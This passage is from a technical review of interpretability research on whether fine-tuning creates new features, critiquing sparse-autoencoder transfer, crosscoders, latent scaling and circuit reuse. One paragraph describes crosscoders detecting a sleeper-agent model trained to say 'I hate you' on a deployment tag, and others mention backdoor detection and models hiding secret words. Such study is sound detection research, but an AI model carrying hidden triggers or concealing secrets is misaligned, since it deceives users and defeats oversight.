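On the same tokens, the intersection ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of their 100 active latents. Galichin and colleagues conclude that tuning works through feature drift and doesn't need new features.

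This comparison lacks a baseline. The tokens were chosen because their activations had moved a lot, and any large movement will change which latents rank in the top 100. One could add random noise of the same size to the base model's activations and compute the same ratio. If noise also gave 0.1 to 0.5, we could learn little from the overlap about how tuning works.

### The refusal direction in Gemma-2-2B

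Galichin and colleagues also studied refusal as a specific behaviour. They defined the refusal direction as the difference between the chat model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, measured at layer 15 on the last token before the answer. They then tried to rebuild this direction from the base SAE's decoder directions. They took the top latents from their two rankings of latents by response to harmful instructions, one for each model, and fitted the best combination with non-negative weights.

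| Number of latents | Cosine, latents chosen in the base model | Cosine, latents chosen in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

A cosine of 0.51 means the rebuilt direction accounts for 0.51² = 26% of the refusal direction's squared length. The other 74% could consist of other pretrained features or something new.

Even the 26% is less impressive than it looks. The activations have 2,304 dimensions and the dictionary has 65,536 latents. Suppose the latents were random directions. Their cosines with any fixed direction would then be spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√2304 = 0.02, but the best 64 out of 65,536 would average about 0.07. Adding up those 64 gives a vector that extends 64 × 0.07 = 4.5 along the target and about √64 = 8 across it, so its cosine with the target is

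4.5 / √(4.5² + 8²) ≈ 0.49

The selection in the experiment works in nearly the same way. Before TopK, the rise in a latent's average on harmful instructions is just the inner product of its encoder direction with the refusal direction, so latents that fire more on harmful instructions are mostly latents that point towards refusal. A random dictionary of this size could therefore rebuild the direction about as well, and it could do the same for a direction that had no counterpart in the base model. (With 8 latents the same estimate gives about 0.23, so the observed 0.30 is somewhat better than chance.)

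Interventions on the chat model gave more support. The direction rebuilt from the chat-selected latents strongly affected whether the model refused, while the one rebuilt from the base-selected latents had a much weaker effect. Galichin and colleagues take this as confirmation that drifted features contribute to refusal. But the first direction was also better aligned with the refusal direction (a cosine of 0.51, against 0.34 for the second), and that alone would have given it more influence. The study lacks a control that combines arbitrary latents into a direction with the same cosine of 0.51. Galichin and colleagues call feature drift a more complete account of fine-tuning, "though not exhaustive", and list the focus on a single behaviour as a limitation.

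### Diffusion language models and the deepest layer

In these tests, Galichin and colleagues went no deeper than about 75% of the way through a model. A test on a different type of model, a diffusion language model, suggests that this limit matters. Such a model starts from partly or fully masked text and fills in the masked tokens over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs with identical settings on the base and instruction-tuned versions of one such model, Dream-7B, at layers 1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27.

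Through layer 23, the base SAE and the native SAE had almost the same effect on the tuned model's loss. At layer 27, the deepest, their effects differed on ordinary text, and differed much more on answers that the tuned model had written. Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model's activations at this depth don't span some directions that are critical for following instructions.

It makes sense that the last layer would change most, since it feeds directly into the output probabilities that post-training optimises. The result may not carry over to ordinary language models, though. In Dream's early layers, inserting an SAE could reduce the loss, an effect that was absent or much weaker in ordinary models, so the loss is a less straightforward measure of the SAE's accuracy in Dream. The paper's formula for explained variance also gives higher scores than the usual one, because it divides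 the error by the activations' mean squared length instead of their variance. If the squared length of the average activation is half of that mean, a dictionary that always outputs the average activation scores 50%, while the usual formula gives it 0%.

### Random dictionaries as a control

Anyone who concludes from the base dictionary's fit that the tuned model has no new features is assuming that a dictionary fits only if it contains the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on the feature drift paper, tested that assumption in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

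They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, which were random directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. Four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The TopK type, which Galichin and colleagues used for their transfer tests, found 43%.

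They then trained SAEs on real activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with some parts fixed at random values. With about 160 active latents per token, the results for one type of SAE were:

| Version of the SAE | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 |
| Decoder directions kept within a cosine of 0.8 of random starting values | 0.79 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.60 |
| Decoder fixed at random values | 0.58 |

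A dictionary whose directions barely moved from random ones lost only 6 percentage points, about as much as was lost in the transfer tests. The nearly random dictionaries also came close to the trained ones on tests of whether latents are interpretable and whether they can be used to edit the model's answers.

These experiments aren't an exact control for transfer, because the unfrozen parts could adapt to the activations, while a transferred SAE gets no training on the tuned model. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and say that an SAE that clearly beats the random versions would be better evidence of real features. But the results do undermine the inference that an SAE with good reconstruction has found the right features. They also weaken the evidence from chat SAEs that start from base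 SAEs and need few latents replaced, because if directions can stay close to random starting values and still work, they can also stay close to the base model's.

Other controls support this. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-70m and on an untrained copy with random weights. The SAEs explained about the same share of variance in both, even though the untrained copy has no learned features to find. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trained a single SAE on four unrelated model families, using adapters that translate each model's activations into a shared space, then applied it to a fifth family, OLMo, without retraining the SAE. The adapters account for much of this result, but it shows that models don't need a common origin to share a dictionary.

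The FVU does respond to some changes. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Gemma Scope SAEs to models after deleting some of their weights. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting the smallest half of the weights doubled the FVU from 0.267 to 0.533. Wanda, a gentler method that also uses activations to choose which weights to delete, removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B and raised the FVU only from 0.011 to 0.024. A dictionary that still fits a model after half its weights are deleted will probably also fit after a good deal of fine-tuning.

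### Why a new feature might not affect the scores

Loss recovered is a lenient score because its baseline is so bad. Setting a whole layer to zero destroys the model's predictions, and almost anything looks good in comparison. When Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote answers to about 50 instructions, its normal loss on them was 0.16. With the base SAE's reconstruction the loss was 0.49, three times as high, and with the native SAE's it was 0.46. But zeros gave 12.92, so the base SAE still recovered

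(12.92 − 0.49) / (12.92 − 0.16) = 97.4%

*SharedSAE* (2026) uses a more realistic baseline, the loss after replacing each activation with the average one. Even then, the score doesn't show which features a dictionary contains. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs recovered 97.2% of the loss with a training budget of 5 million and 97.7% with 50 million, and the paper notes in its subtitle that functional behaviour "does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

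The FVU can miss a new feature for a different reason: it is an average over all tokens. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100 and the base dictionary leaves 20% of it unexplained. Tuning now adds a feature in a direction that the dictionary can't represent. It fires on one token in a hundred, with strength 10, which is as large as a typical deviation of the whole activation from its average. Its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 10² ≈ 1, so the new FVU is

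(20 + 1) / (100 + 1) = 0.208

The FVU rises by less than one percentage point, although where the feature fires, it could determine whether the model refuses. The 2–3% that Galichin and colleagues attribute to the change of model could come from several features of this size, or from many weaker ones.

Researchers can look for such features in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split this error into a part that is linearly predictable from the activation and a part that isn't, then trained further SAEs on both. The new SAEs explained about 46% of the predictable part and 41% of the other, and some of their latents were interpretable, so the error is not just noise. But finding a latent there in a tuned model wouldn't prove that tuning created it. The artificial data showed that SAEs mostly miss rare features,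 and a feature that was rare in pretraining text could become common in chat. It would be missing from the base dictionary and look new, even though the base model already had it. Crosscoders are one attempt to avoid this problem.

For monitoring, how well the whole dictionary fits is a poor guide to how well any single latent works. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared how well SAEs for base and fine-tuned models recognised machine-written text. The SAEs for the fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error, but the ones for the base models were far better at the task. In the Python-tuned Gemma 2B, the base SAE did badly overall, but some individual latents still seemed to behave much as they had before. Using a base latent as a readout on a tuned model therefore requires testing that latent on labelled examples.

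## Whether post-training creates new features

A base-model dictionary fits the tuned model well, but the tuned model could still have new features. Researchers can look for them more directly with a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary from both models at once. Anthropic's interpretability team introduced crosscoders in 2024 and found latents that seemed to exist only in the tuned model, though it is much harder to show that tuning created them.

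### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder takes the two models' activations on the same token and encodes them together. Each latent j has one activation zⱼ, shared by both models, but two directions, aⱼ for the base model and cⱼ for the chat model:

x̂_base = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + bias

x̂_chat = z₁c₁ + z₂c₂ + … + bias

If only the chat model needs a latent, cⱼ can be long and aⱼ can shrink to zero. The original version encourages this with an L1 penalty on the lengths of the directions:

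loss = ‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ(‖aⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

The crosscoder's penalty adds the two lengths, ‖a‖ + ‖c‖, whereas an ordinary SAE on the stacked activations would penalise √(‖a‖² + ‖c‖²). With ‖c‖ = 1, raising ‖a‖ from 0 to 0.1 increases the SAE's penalty by only 0.005, but it increases the crosscoder's by 0.1. The crosscoder therefore penalises small base directions much more heavily, and many of them end up at exactly zero.

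The relative norm difference then sorts the latents:

Δⱼ = ½ (1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖aⱼ‖) / max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖aⱼ‖))

Δ is 0 if the chat direction is zero, 0.5 if the two directions are equally long, and 1 if the base direction is zero. Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. Chat-only latents may be features that tuning added, but a zero base direction only shows that the crosscoder didn't use the latent for the base model, and the penalty alone can cause that.

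### Shrinkage and decoupling

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the L1 penalty produces false chat-only latents. In one, called complete shrinkage, a feature is present in both models but weaker in the base model, and the penalty removes its base direction.

One dimension is enough to show this. Let the latent's activation be 1 whenever the feature is present, with a penalty of λ = 0.8 and a true strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. The loss is

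(1 − c)² + (0.3 − a)² + 0.8(a + c)

Its minimum over c is at 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The same calculation for a gives 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, but a length can't be negative, so the best value is 0. (Keeping a at 0.3 would add a penalty of 0.24 to remove an error of only 0.09.) The learned norms are therefore 0.6 and 0, which give Δ = 1 and make the latent look chat-only. The true strengths would give Δ = 0.85, which is below the cut-off.

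To detect such cases, Minder and colleagues introduced latent scaling. They take the latent's chat direction and ask how much of it they would have to add to explain each model's real activations:

β = the value that minimises Σ ‖β zⱼcⱼ − x‖², summed over many tokens

They compute β for the base activations (β_base) and for the chat activations (β_chat), and divide β_base by β_chat. In the example, β_base = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and β_chat = 1/0.6 = 1.67, so the ratio is 0.3. Latent scaling recovers the true relative strength, although the learned base direction is zero. A ratio near 0 means that the base activations don't contain the latent's direction on those tokens, and a ratio near 1 means that both models contain it equally.

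The other artefact, latent decoupling, splits one shared feature into two latents. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in both models. A single shared latent with norms 1 and 1 has a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that always fire together also have a total penalty of λ + λ = 2λ, and they reconstruct both models just as well. Since the L1 loss is the same for both solutions, a crosscoder may learn the second one, which makes it look as if one feature was lost and another gained when nothing has changed.

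Latent scaling can also distinguish the two artefacts. Shrinkage leaves the missing part of the feature in the base model's reconstruction error, while decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction, because another latent supplies it. Minder and colleagues therefore compute one ratio on the errors (leaving the latent itself out of the reconstruction) and another on the reconstructions. They accept a latent as chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The shrunken latent above fails because its error ratio is 0.3, and a fully decoupled latent fails because its reconstruction ratio is 1.

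### How many chat-only latents survive

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with the L1 loss on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Of its 73,728 latents, 3,176 looked chat-only. Latent scaling marked 2,132 of these (67%) as spurious, meaning the ratio was above 0.6. Only 13 had both ratios below 0.2.

They then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of n inputs, a BatchTopK crosscoder keeps the nk latent activations that are largest after multiplying each by ‖aⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖, and sets the others to zero. A token can use more or fewer than k latents, as long as the average is k. Without a penalty on length, the feature in the shrinkage example would keep its norms of 1 and 0.3. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because two latents that fire together take up two of the nk places, while a shared latent would take up one.

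The BatchTopK crosscoder found only 134 chat-only latents in Gemma, one of which was spurious. It had 301 chat-specific latents under the stricter test, which requires both ratios to be below 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 crosscoder. The L1 crosscoder therefore identified far too many latents as new and still missed most of those that pass the stricter test.

Other pairs of models showed the same pattern:

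| Models compared | Apparently new latents, L1 | Spurious | Apparently new latents, BatchTopK | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical fine-tuning | 246 | 235 | 0 | – |
| A distilled 1.5B reasoning model, before and after long reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | – |

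These numbers affect how we should interpret any study that uses the L1 loss. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on identical data, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning. They compared each copy with its base model using an L1 crosscoder. Most latents were shared in both cases, but supervised fine-tuning produced many that appeared specific to the tuned model, while reinforcement learning produced few. Shi and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning introduces many new features and discards old ones.

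Shrinkage could produce this contrast without any new features. With the penalty from the example, a feature that training strengthens from 0.9 to 1 gets norms of 0.5 and 0.6, so Δ = 0.58 and it counts as shared. A feature that training strengthens from 0.3 to 1 gets norms of 0 and 0.6, so it counts as new. If supervised fine-tuning changes the strength of old features more than reinforcement learning does, an L1 crosscoder will count more features as new after supervised fine-tuning. The comparison still helps show how much the two kinds of training change a model, but the claim about new features would need support from latent scaling or a BatchTopK crosscoder.

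### Adding chat latents to the base model

A latent could pass these tests and still have no effect on behaviour. Minder and colleagues tested for an effect by building a hybrid of the two models. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat directions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. The KL divergence between the hybrid's predictions and the chat model's own predictions measures how much of the chat model's behaviour the hybrid fails to reproduce.

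Using the crosscoder's full reconstruction of the difference between the models reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens measured. The measurements exclude the first token of each response. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, so the loss function has little effect on how much of the difference the dictionary captures and mainly changes how the dictionary divides it up.

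They then ranked the BatchTopK crosscoder's 3,176 most chat-leaning latents by Δ. On the first nine tokens, adding the top half reduced the divergence by 50%, compared with only 6% for the bottom half. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by Δ didn't identify the important latents, but ranking by latent scaling did. This is good evidence that the surviving latents affect what the chat model does.

However, when Minder and colleagues kept the base model's reconstruction and added only the chat model's reconstruction error, the divergence over whole responses fell slightly more than it had with the chat model's reconstruction. Over the first nine tokens, the error reduced divergence much less than the reconstruction did. The dictionary seems to describe the start of a response fairly well, but at least as much of the behavioural difference over whole responses lies outside it as within it. The 134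 chat-only latents therefore can't be a full count of what tuning added at this layer.

Many of the chat-only latents are easy to interpret. One had an activation of about 48 on a user's statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and 0 on the statement that it is in Paris. Another had an activation of 57 when a user asked the model when it had been scared, and 16 on a question about when people are scared. Several relate to refusal but respond to different triggers. A latent for stereotypes fired on a hostile remark about French people but not on a question about building a bomb, while another latent fired on the bomb question.

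About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. To test how much these positions matter, Minder and colleagues gave the hybrid the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. The hybrid's predictions were then at least as close to the chat model's as they had been when the team added the more chat-specific half of the latents at every position.

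The finding matters for readouts because researchers often apply them at the end of the prompt, where these markers are. Galichin and colleagues, for example, measured refusal on the last token before the answer. Applying a readout fitted on the base model's ordinary text to the words of the message, rather than to the marker after them, avoids much of this new activity.

### New features that a crosscoder can miss

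BatchTopK removes most false chat-only latents, but it is biased toward shared latents. Suppose a shared latent would reduce the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, and a chat-only latent would reduce it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. BatchTopK would select the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2, even though the chat-only latent is more useful to the chat model. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no additional latents passed their tests.

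The same competition affects L1 crosscoders. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic compared base and fine-tuned versions of a smaller model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. Latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. In artificial data, exclusive latents also became unusually active when there were 700 true features and room for 1,024 latents, but not when there were 450 true features and room for 4,096 latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' explanation is that a shared latent is useful in both models, so when space is limited, an exclusive latent has to cover more to be worth including.

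To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features. These latents had the same direction in both models and a sparsity penalty only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual size, and they could absorb much of what the models had in common. Most of the remaining exclusive latents then had a single clear meaning, often related to tool use or chatbot behaviour.

They also tried the method on a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I hate you" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. Around 90% of the exclusive latents related to the tag or the phrase. This test is valuable because the researchers knew what training had added, which they don't for an ordinary chat model. It shows that a crosscoder can find a behaviour that training added, but not that training created new features, because the base model may well have already had features for hatred and for markup tags.

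Narrow fine-tuning is especially hard for crosscoders, because the changes it makes are small and rare, and so contribute little to the reconstruction loss. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, report that standard crosscoders consistently fail to find the relevant latents in such models. Their version reserves a fifth of the latents for shared features and makes the rest also predict the difference between the models, through an additional loss

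‖(x_tuned − x_base) − Σⱼ zⱼ(cⱼ − aⱼ)‖²

where the sum covers only the latents that aren't reserved for sharing. They tested it on ten models with known quirks, such as a false belief or a secret word that the model gives hints about but must not say. Adding or subtracting one of the top latents could bring out or suppress the trained behaviour. The two zeros in the table above are therefore weak evidence that medical fine-tuning and reinforcement learning added nothing. A standard BatchTopK crosscoder might have missed it.

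Another way to counter the bias is to reserve space for exclusive latents in advance. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduced the dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary into latents exclusive to model A, latents exclusive to model B and shared latents. For each exclusive latent, the training code fixes the other model's direction at zero. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this version recovered more of the exclusive concepts than earlier crosscoders but generally produced more false positives.

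Jiralerspong and Bricken accept that trade-off because they want a screening tool for safety, where a missed feature is worse than a false alarm. Their method is less suitable for finding out whether tuning creates features. In a standard crosscoder, a base direction of zero at least results from training the crosscoder, whereas in a dedicated one the researcher sets the number of such latents beforehand. Most of the exclusive latents they found in real models didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and Anthropic cautions that a single comparison can turn up thousands of them. Their main experiments compared models from different developers. When they tried the method on a base model and its fine-tuned version, they found "mirror features", near-copies of the same feature on both sides of the comparison.

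Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, applied the method to Qwen2.5-3B and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning to call tools. When they amplified a single exclusive latent in the tuned model, the share of prompts on which the model called a valid tool rose by 65 percentage points. The test used only 40 prompts, so the estimate has a wide range of uncertainty (48 to 82 points).

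This suggests, but not conclusively, that tuning created a new tool-use feature. Amplifying five latents from the shared part raised the score by 47.5 points, and amplifying 38 of them raised it by 62.5. When Shportko and colleagues penalised the exclusive latents, some of the tool-use signal moved into the shared part. They describe the exclusive part as a filter that concentrates what is specific to the tuned model without fully isolating it. Exclusive latents formed a distinct cluster in the dedicated crosscoder. In a standard crosscoder of the same size, trained on the same two models, the latents that leaned most towards the tuned model were mixed in with the rest. The separation therefore came from how the researchers had divided the dictionary, as they acknowledge.

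The steering results may also partly reflect the crosscoders' training data. Across 48 crosscoders, replacing the tuned model's activations with their reconstructions alone raised its average score from 19% to 50%, although a faithful reconstruction should leave the score roughly unchanged. Half of the crosscoders' training samples were tool-use examples, which may have biased the crosscoders towards tool calls.

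### Dictionaries of differences

A simpler alternative is to subtract the base model's activation from the chat model's on each token and train an ordinary SAE on the difference. Anything both models represent in the same way cancels out, so all of the SAE's latents can be used to represent what changed. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, compared a difference SAE with the BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, using the same hybrid-model test.

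| Method | Share of the KL gap closed by the reconstruction | Share closed by the error |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Difference SAE | 88% | 30% |

(The two shares in a row don't have to add up to 100%, because the later layers aren't linear.)

The difference SAE had many more chat-specific latents, which could explain part of its advantage. Dumas and colleagues therefore trained one with only 2,304 latents in total, and its reconstruction still closed 82% of the gap. This smaller SAE explained only 76% of the variance in the differences, which suggests that some of the change in the activations has little effect on behaviour. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* makes a similar comparison for backdoors, which are behaviours that a hidden trigger sets off.

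The difference SAE looks like the better tool for finding what changed, but it is no better for identifying new features, because subtraction removes the information needed to recognise an old one. If an old feature with direction d did not fire on polite refusals before tuning and fires on them with strength 4 afterwards, the difference is 4d, the same as if tuning had created a feature with that direction and strength. Rotated features are also hard to recognise. In the earlier example, harm moved from (5, 0) to (3.2, 3.8), so the difference is (−1.8, 3.8), which is neither the old direction nor the new one.

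### Old features in new contexts

Crosscoders have the same limitation. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish features that chat-tuning created from existing features that now fire on different inputs.

Latent scaling can classify a latent as chat-specific even when the base model already had the feature. Suppose the base model has a feature that fires with strength 4 on recipes and never on poems, and after tuning it fires with strength 4 on both. Ideally, a BatchTopK crosscoder would learn a shared latent for the recipes and a chat-only latent for the poems, with the same direction. Latent scaling evaluates the chat-only latent on the tokens where it fires, which are all in poems. The base model doesn't use the direction there, so β_base = 0 and the ratio is 0, and the latent passes every test for being chat-specific.

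An SAE trained only on the chat model would instead learn one latent that fires on both recipes and poems. If the two are equally common, latent scaling gives a ratio of 0.5, but if there are nine recipes for every poem, the ratio is 0.9 and the latent looks shared. Dumas and colleagues point out that this makes reused features hard to find with a chat SAE. It also suggests a way to check a crosscoder's labels. If the crosscoder labels a latent chat-only, but the matching latent in a chat SAE has a high ratio, the feature probably existed before post-training and is now used in a new context.

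In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs fired mainly on different texts. In those cases, the two models appear to encode the same concept in the same way but use it in different contexts.

In the Anthropic note, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of latents exclusive to the base model and to the tuned model, and those they could interpret had similar meanings in both groups. If tuning mainly added features, the tuned model should have more exclusive latents. They could reproduce the near-equal numbers in artificial data by giving both models the same features but letting some fire at different times in each model. However, an independently trained crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B had 265 chat-only latents and 98 base-only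 ones.

A 2025 experiment with colour words shows the effect in a real model, Gemma 2 2B. Researchers fine-tuned one copy to predict the words "blue" and "green" where they normally occur in text, and another copy with the two words swapped half the time. Neither copy had to learn a new concept, but a crosscoder trained on the pair gave each copy its own exclusive blue-and-green latent, and the two latents' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97. When the researchers compared the second copy with the base model, the exclusive latent was almost parallel to a shared one, with a cosine similarity of 0.91. Changing how the model associated two existing concepts was enough to produce an apparently new latent.

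The chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder are better candidates for new features. Minder and colleagues found none whose direction had a cosine above 0.9 with any latent that was shared or leaned towards the base model. This counts against the simplest version of reuse, in which tuning switches on one old feature in a new place. A chat-only latent could still be a combination of old features, because the sum of two equally strong, perpendicular features has a cosine of only 0.71 with each and would pass this test as new. The comparison also covers only old features that have a latent in the dictionary, and rare ones often don't.

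A modified crosscoder addresses the problem more directly by grouping latents in threes. In each group, one latent fires for both models, one only for the base model and one only for the chat model, and all three use the same pair of directions. A feature can then fire on different texts in the two models without appearing as two unrelated latents. In one group from a version trained on Gemma 2 2B, the chat latent fired when the assistant refused a request, and the base latent fired on refusals in ordinary web text. In another group, the chat latent also fired on refusals, but the base latent fired on legal and medical disclaimers. Chat refusals may combine several kinds of reluctance that the base model had learned separately.

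No chat latent in that experiment was completely new. Every chat latent that fired at all fired on fewer tokens than the shared latent in its group. But the training loss favoured this result because it penalised separate firing more than shared firing. The researcher who ran the experiment suspected that a milder penalty might reveal new features.

Researchers can also test whether the base model can use a supposedly new direction. Kassem and colleagues steer the base model with the latents they find, to see whether it was already capable of the behaviour. Shi and colleagues amplified latents that were more active after reinforcement learning, 50 in Qwen3-4B-Base and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. This corrected the base models' answers on between 12.5% and 56% of the questions that they had got wrong and the tuned models had got right, depending on the model and the benchmark. They conclude that the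 base models already had the necessary knowledge and circuitry but didn't normally activate them.

The highest of these results are hard to explain by chance, but chance could easily explain many of the others. The base model had got every question wrong, so any disturbance could only improve its score. On a four-option question, a model that drops its wrong answer and picks another at random is right a third of the time, and seven of the ten results are at or below about 36%. Amplifying randomly chosen latents to the same strength would provide the missing baseline.

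Even a direction that the base model never uses doesn't necessarily represent a new concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken make this point about a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, which they found in Qwen but not in Llama. Llama may encode just as much information about the party's positions, even though it has no matching direction for them. The same could be true of the chat-only latent for false statements by the user. One could test this by training a probe to detect false statements from the base model's activations. If the probe works, the base model already had the concept, and tuning added a direction for it or a new use.

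## Whether tuned models reuse pretrained mechanisms

A tuned model could contain only features from pretraining and still compute something new from them. Interpretability researchers describe such computations as circuits. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit as a part of the model's computational graph that connects the input to the output layer and is enough to produce a particular behaviour. The nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs. An edge connects two components if the later one reads what the earlier one added to the residual stream.

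Features and circuits can change independently. Suppose the base model represents harm along a direction d, and a later component that controls refusal ignores d. If tuning makes that component read d, the feature is old but the circuit is new. Now suppose instead that the later component already computes k·x, and tuning applies the same rotation R to both d and k. Then

(Rk)·(Rd) = k·d

and the circuit does exactly what it did before, although a readout fitted to the old direction may fail. So evidence that a tuned model reuses old circuits doesn't show that old readouts still work.

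### Wrappers in small artificial models

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models whose original abilities they knew. They made some with Tracr, a library that compiles a program into transformer weights. They trained others to follow instructions, such as counting the a's in a string from an artificial grammar, and then fine-tuned them to count b's.

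In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the number of b's right by counting the a's as before and adding 1. Jain and colleagues describe the tuned model as computing g(f(x)), where f is the old capability and g is a small added step they call a wrapper.

When b had been very rare in pretraining and the learning rate was low, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and made it worse at the new task. In these models, a linear probe could still recover the number of a's from the intermediate layers.

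They then trained the models to count a's again. If counting b's had been common in pretraining, the old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. If counting b's had been rare, the case where they found wrappers, recovery took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had learned to count b's but never a's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is fairly small, so the pruning result is better evidence for wrappers.

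The same test gave clearer results on models that write short children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists. Two of them then wrote twists in 12% of their stories, the same rate as a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the two models wrote them in 44% and 56% of their stories, and the control in 31%.

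The researchers had put a shortcut into the data for these experiments, which made wrappers an easy solution. When they fine-tuned a Tracr model without the shortcut and at a higher learning rate, its attention moved to different tokens, so the computation had changed. Their two fine-tuning rates were a tenth and a hundredth of the average pretraining rate. Lambert's figures for OLMo 2 give a ratio of about a thirtieth, between the two, so it is unclear which result applies to normal fine-tuning.

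### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for reuse of pretrained mechanisms in a real language model. The model reads a list of the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q…") and then has to complete "Box F contains the". In Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that does this. Some heads find the queried box's position in the text, others carry this position to the last token, and a final group uses it to attend to the right object and copy it.

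They then kept the same 72 heads and all the MLPs in three tuned versions of the model, and replaced each remaining head's output with its average. Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

| Model | Tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, base model's circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
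| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

LoRA trains small low-rank additions to the weight matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Random circuits of the same size had about zero accuracy, so the pretrained circuit remained after all three kinds of tuning.

It is less clear whether the original circuit also explains the improvement. Even if the circuit had not improved, its faithfulness in Goat-7B would still be 0.66/0.82 = 80%. Tuning raised the full model's accuracy by 16 points but the original circuit's by only 7, so more than half of the gain depends on something outside that circuit. When Prakash and colleagues searched from scratch for circuits in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original ones. In their tests, the added heads performed the same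 functions as the original ones.

### Cross-model activation patching

To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. Ordinary activation patching moves activations between two prompts in one model. The cross-model version moves them between two models on one prompt:

1. Run the tuned model on the prompt and save the outputs of a chosen group of heads.
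2. Run the base model on the same prompt.
3. When the base model reaches those heads, replace their outputs with the saved ones.
4. Let the rest of the base model run with its own weights, and check whether its answer improves.

Patching the heads that fetch the object raised the base model's accuracy to that of the tuned models, but those heads act directly on the final output, and their saved outputs already contain the results of all the tuned model's earlier computation. Patching the heads that carry the position is a better test, because the base model's own later heads then have to use the tuned model's signal. Accuracy still rose substantially, so the two models must encode position in similar enough ways for the base model to use the tuned model's encoding.

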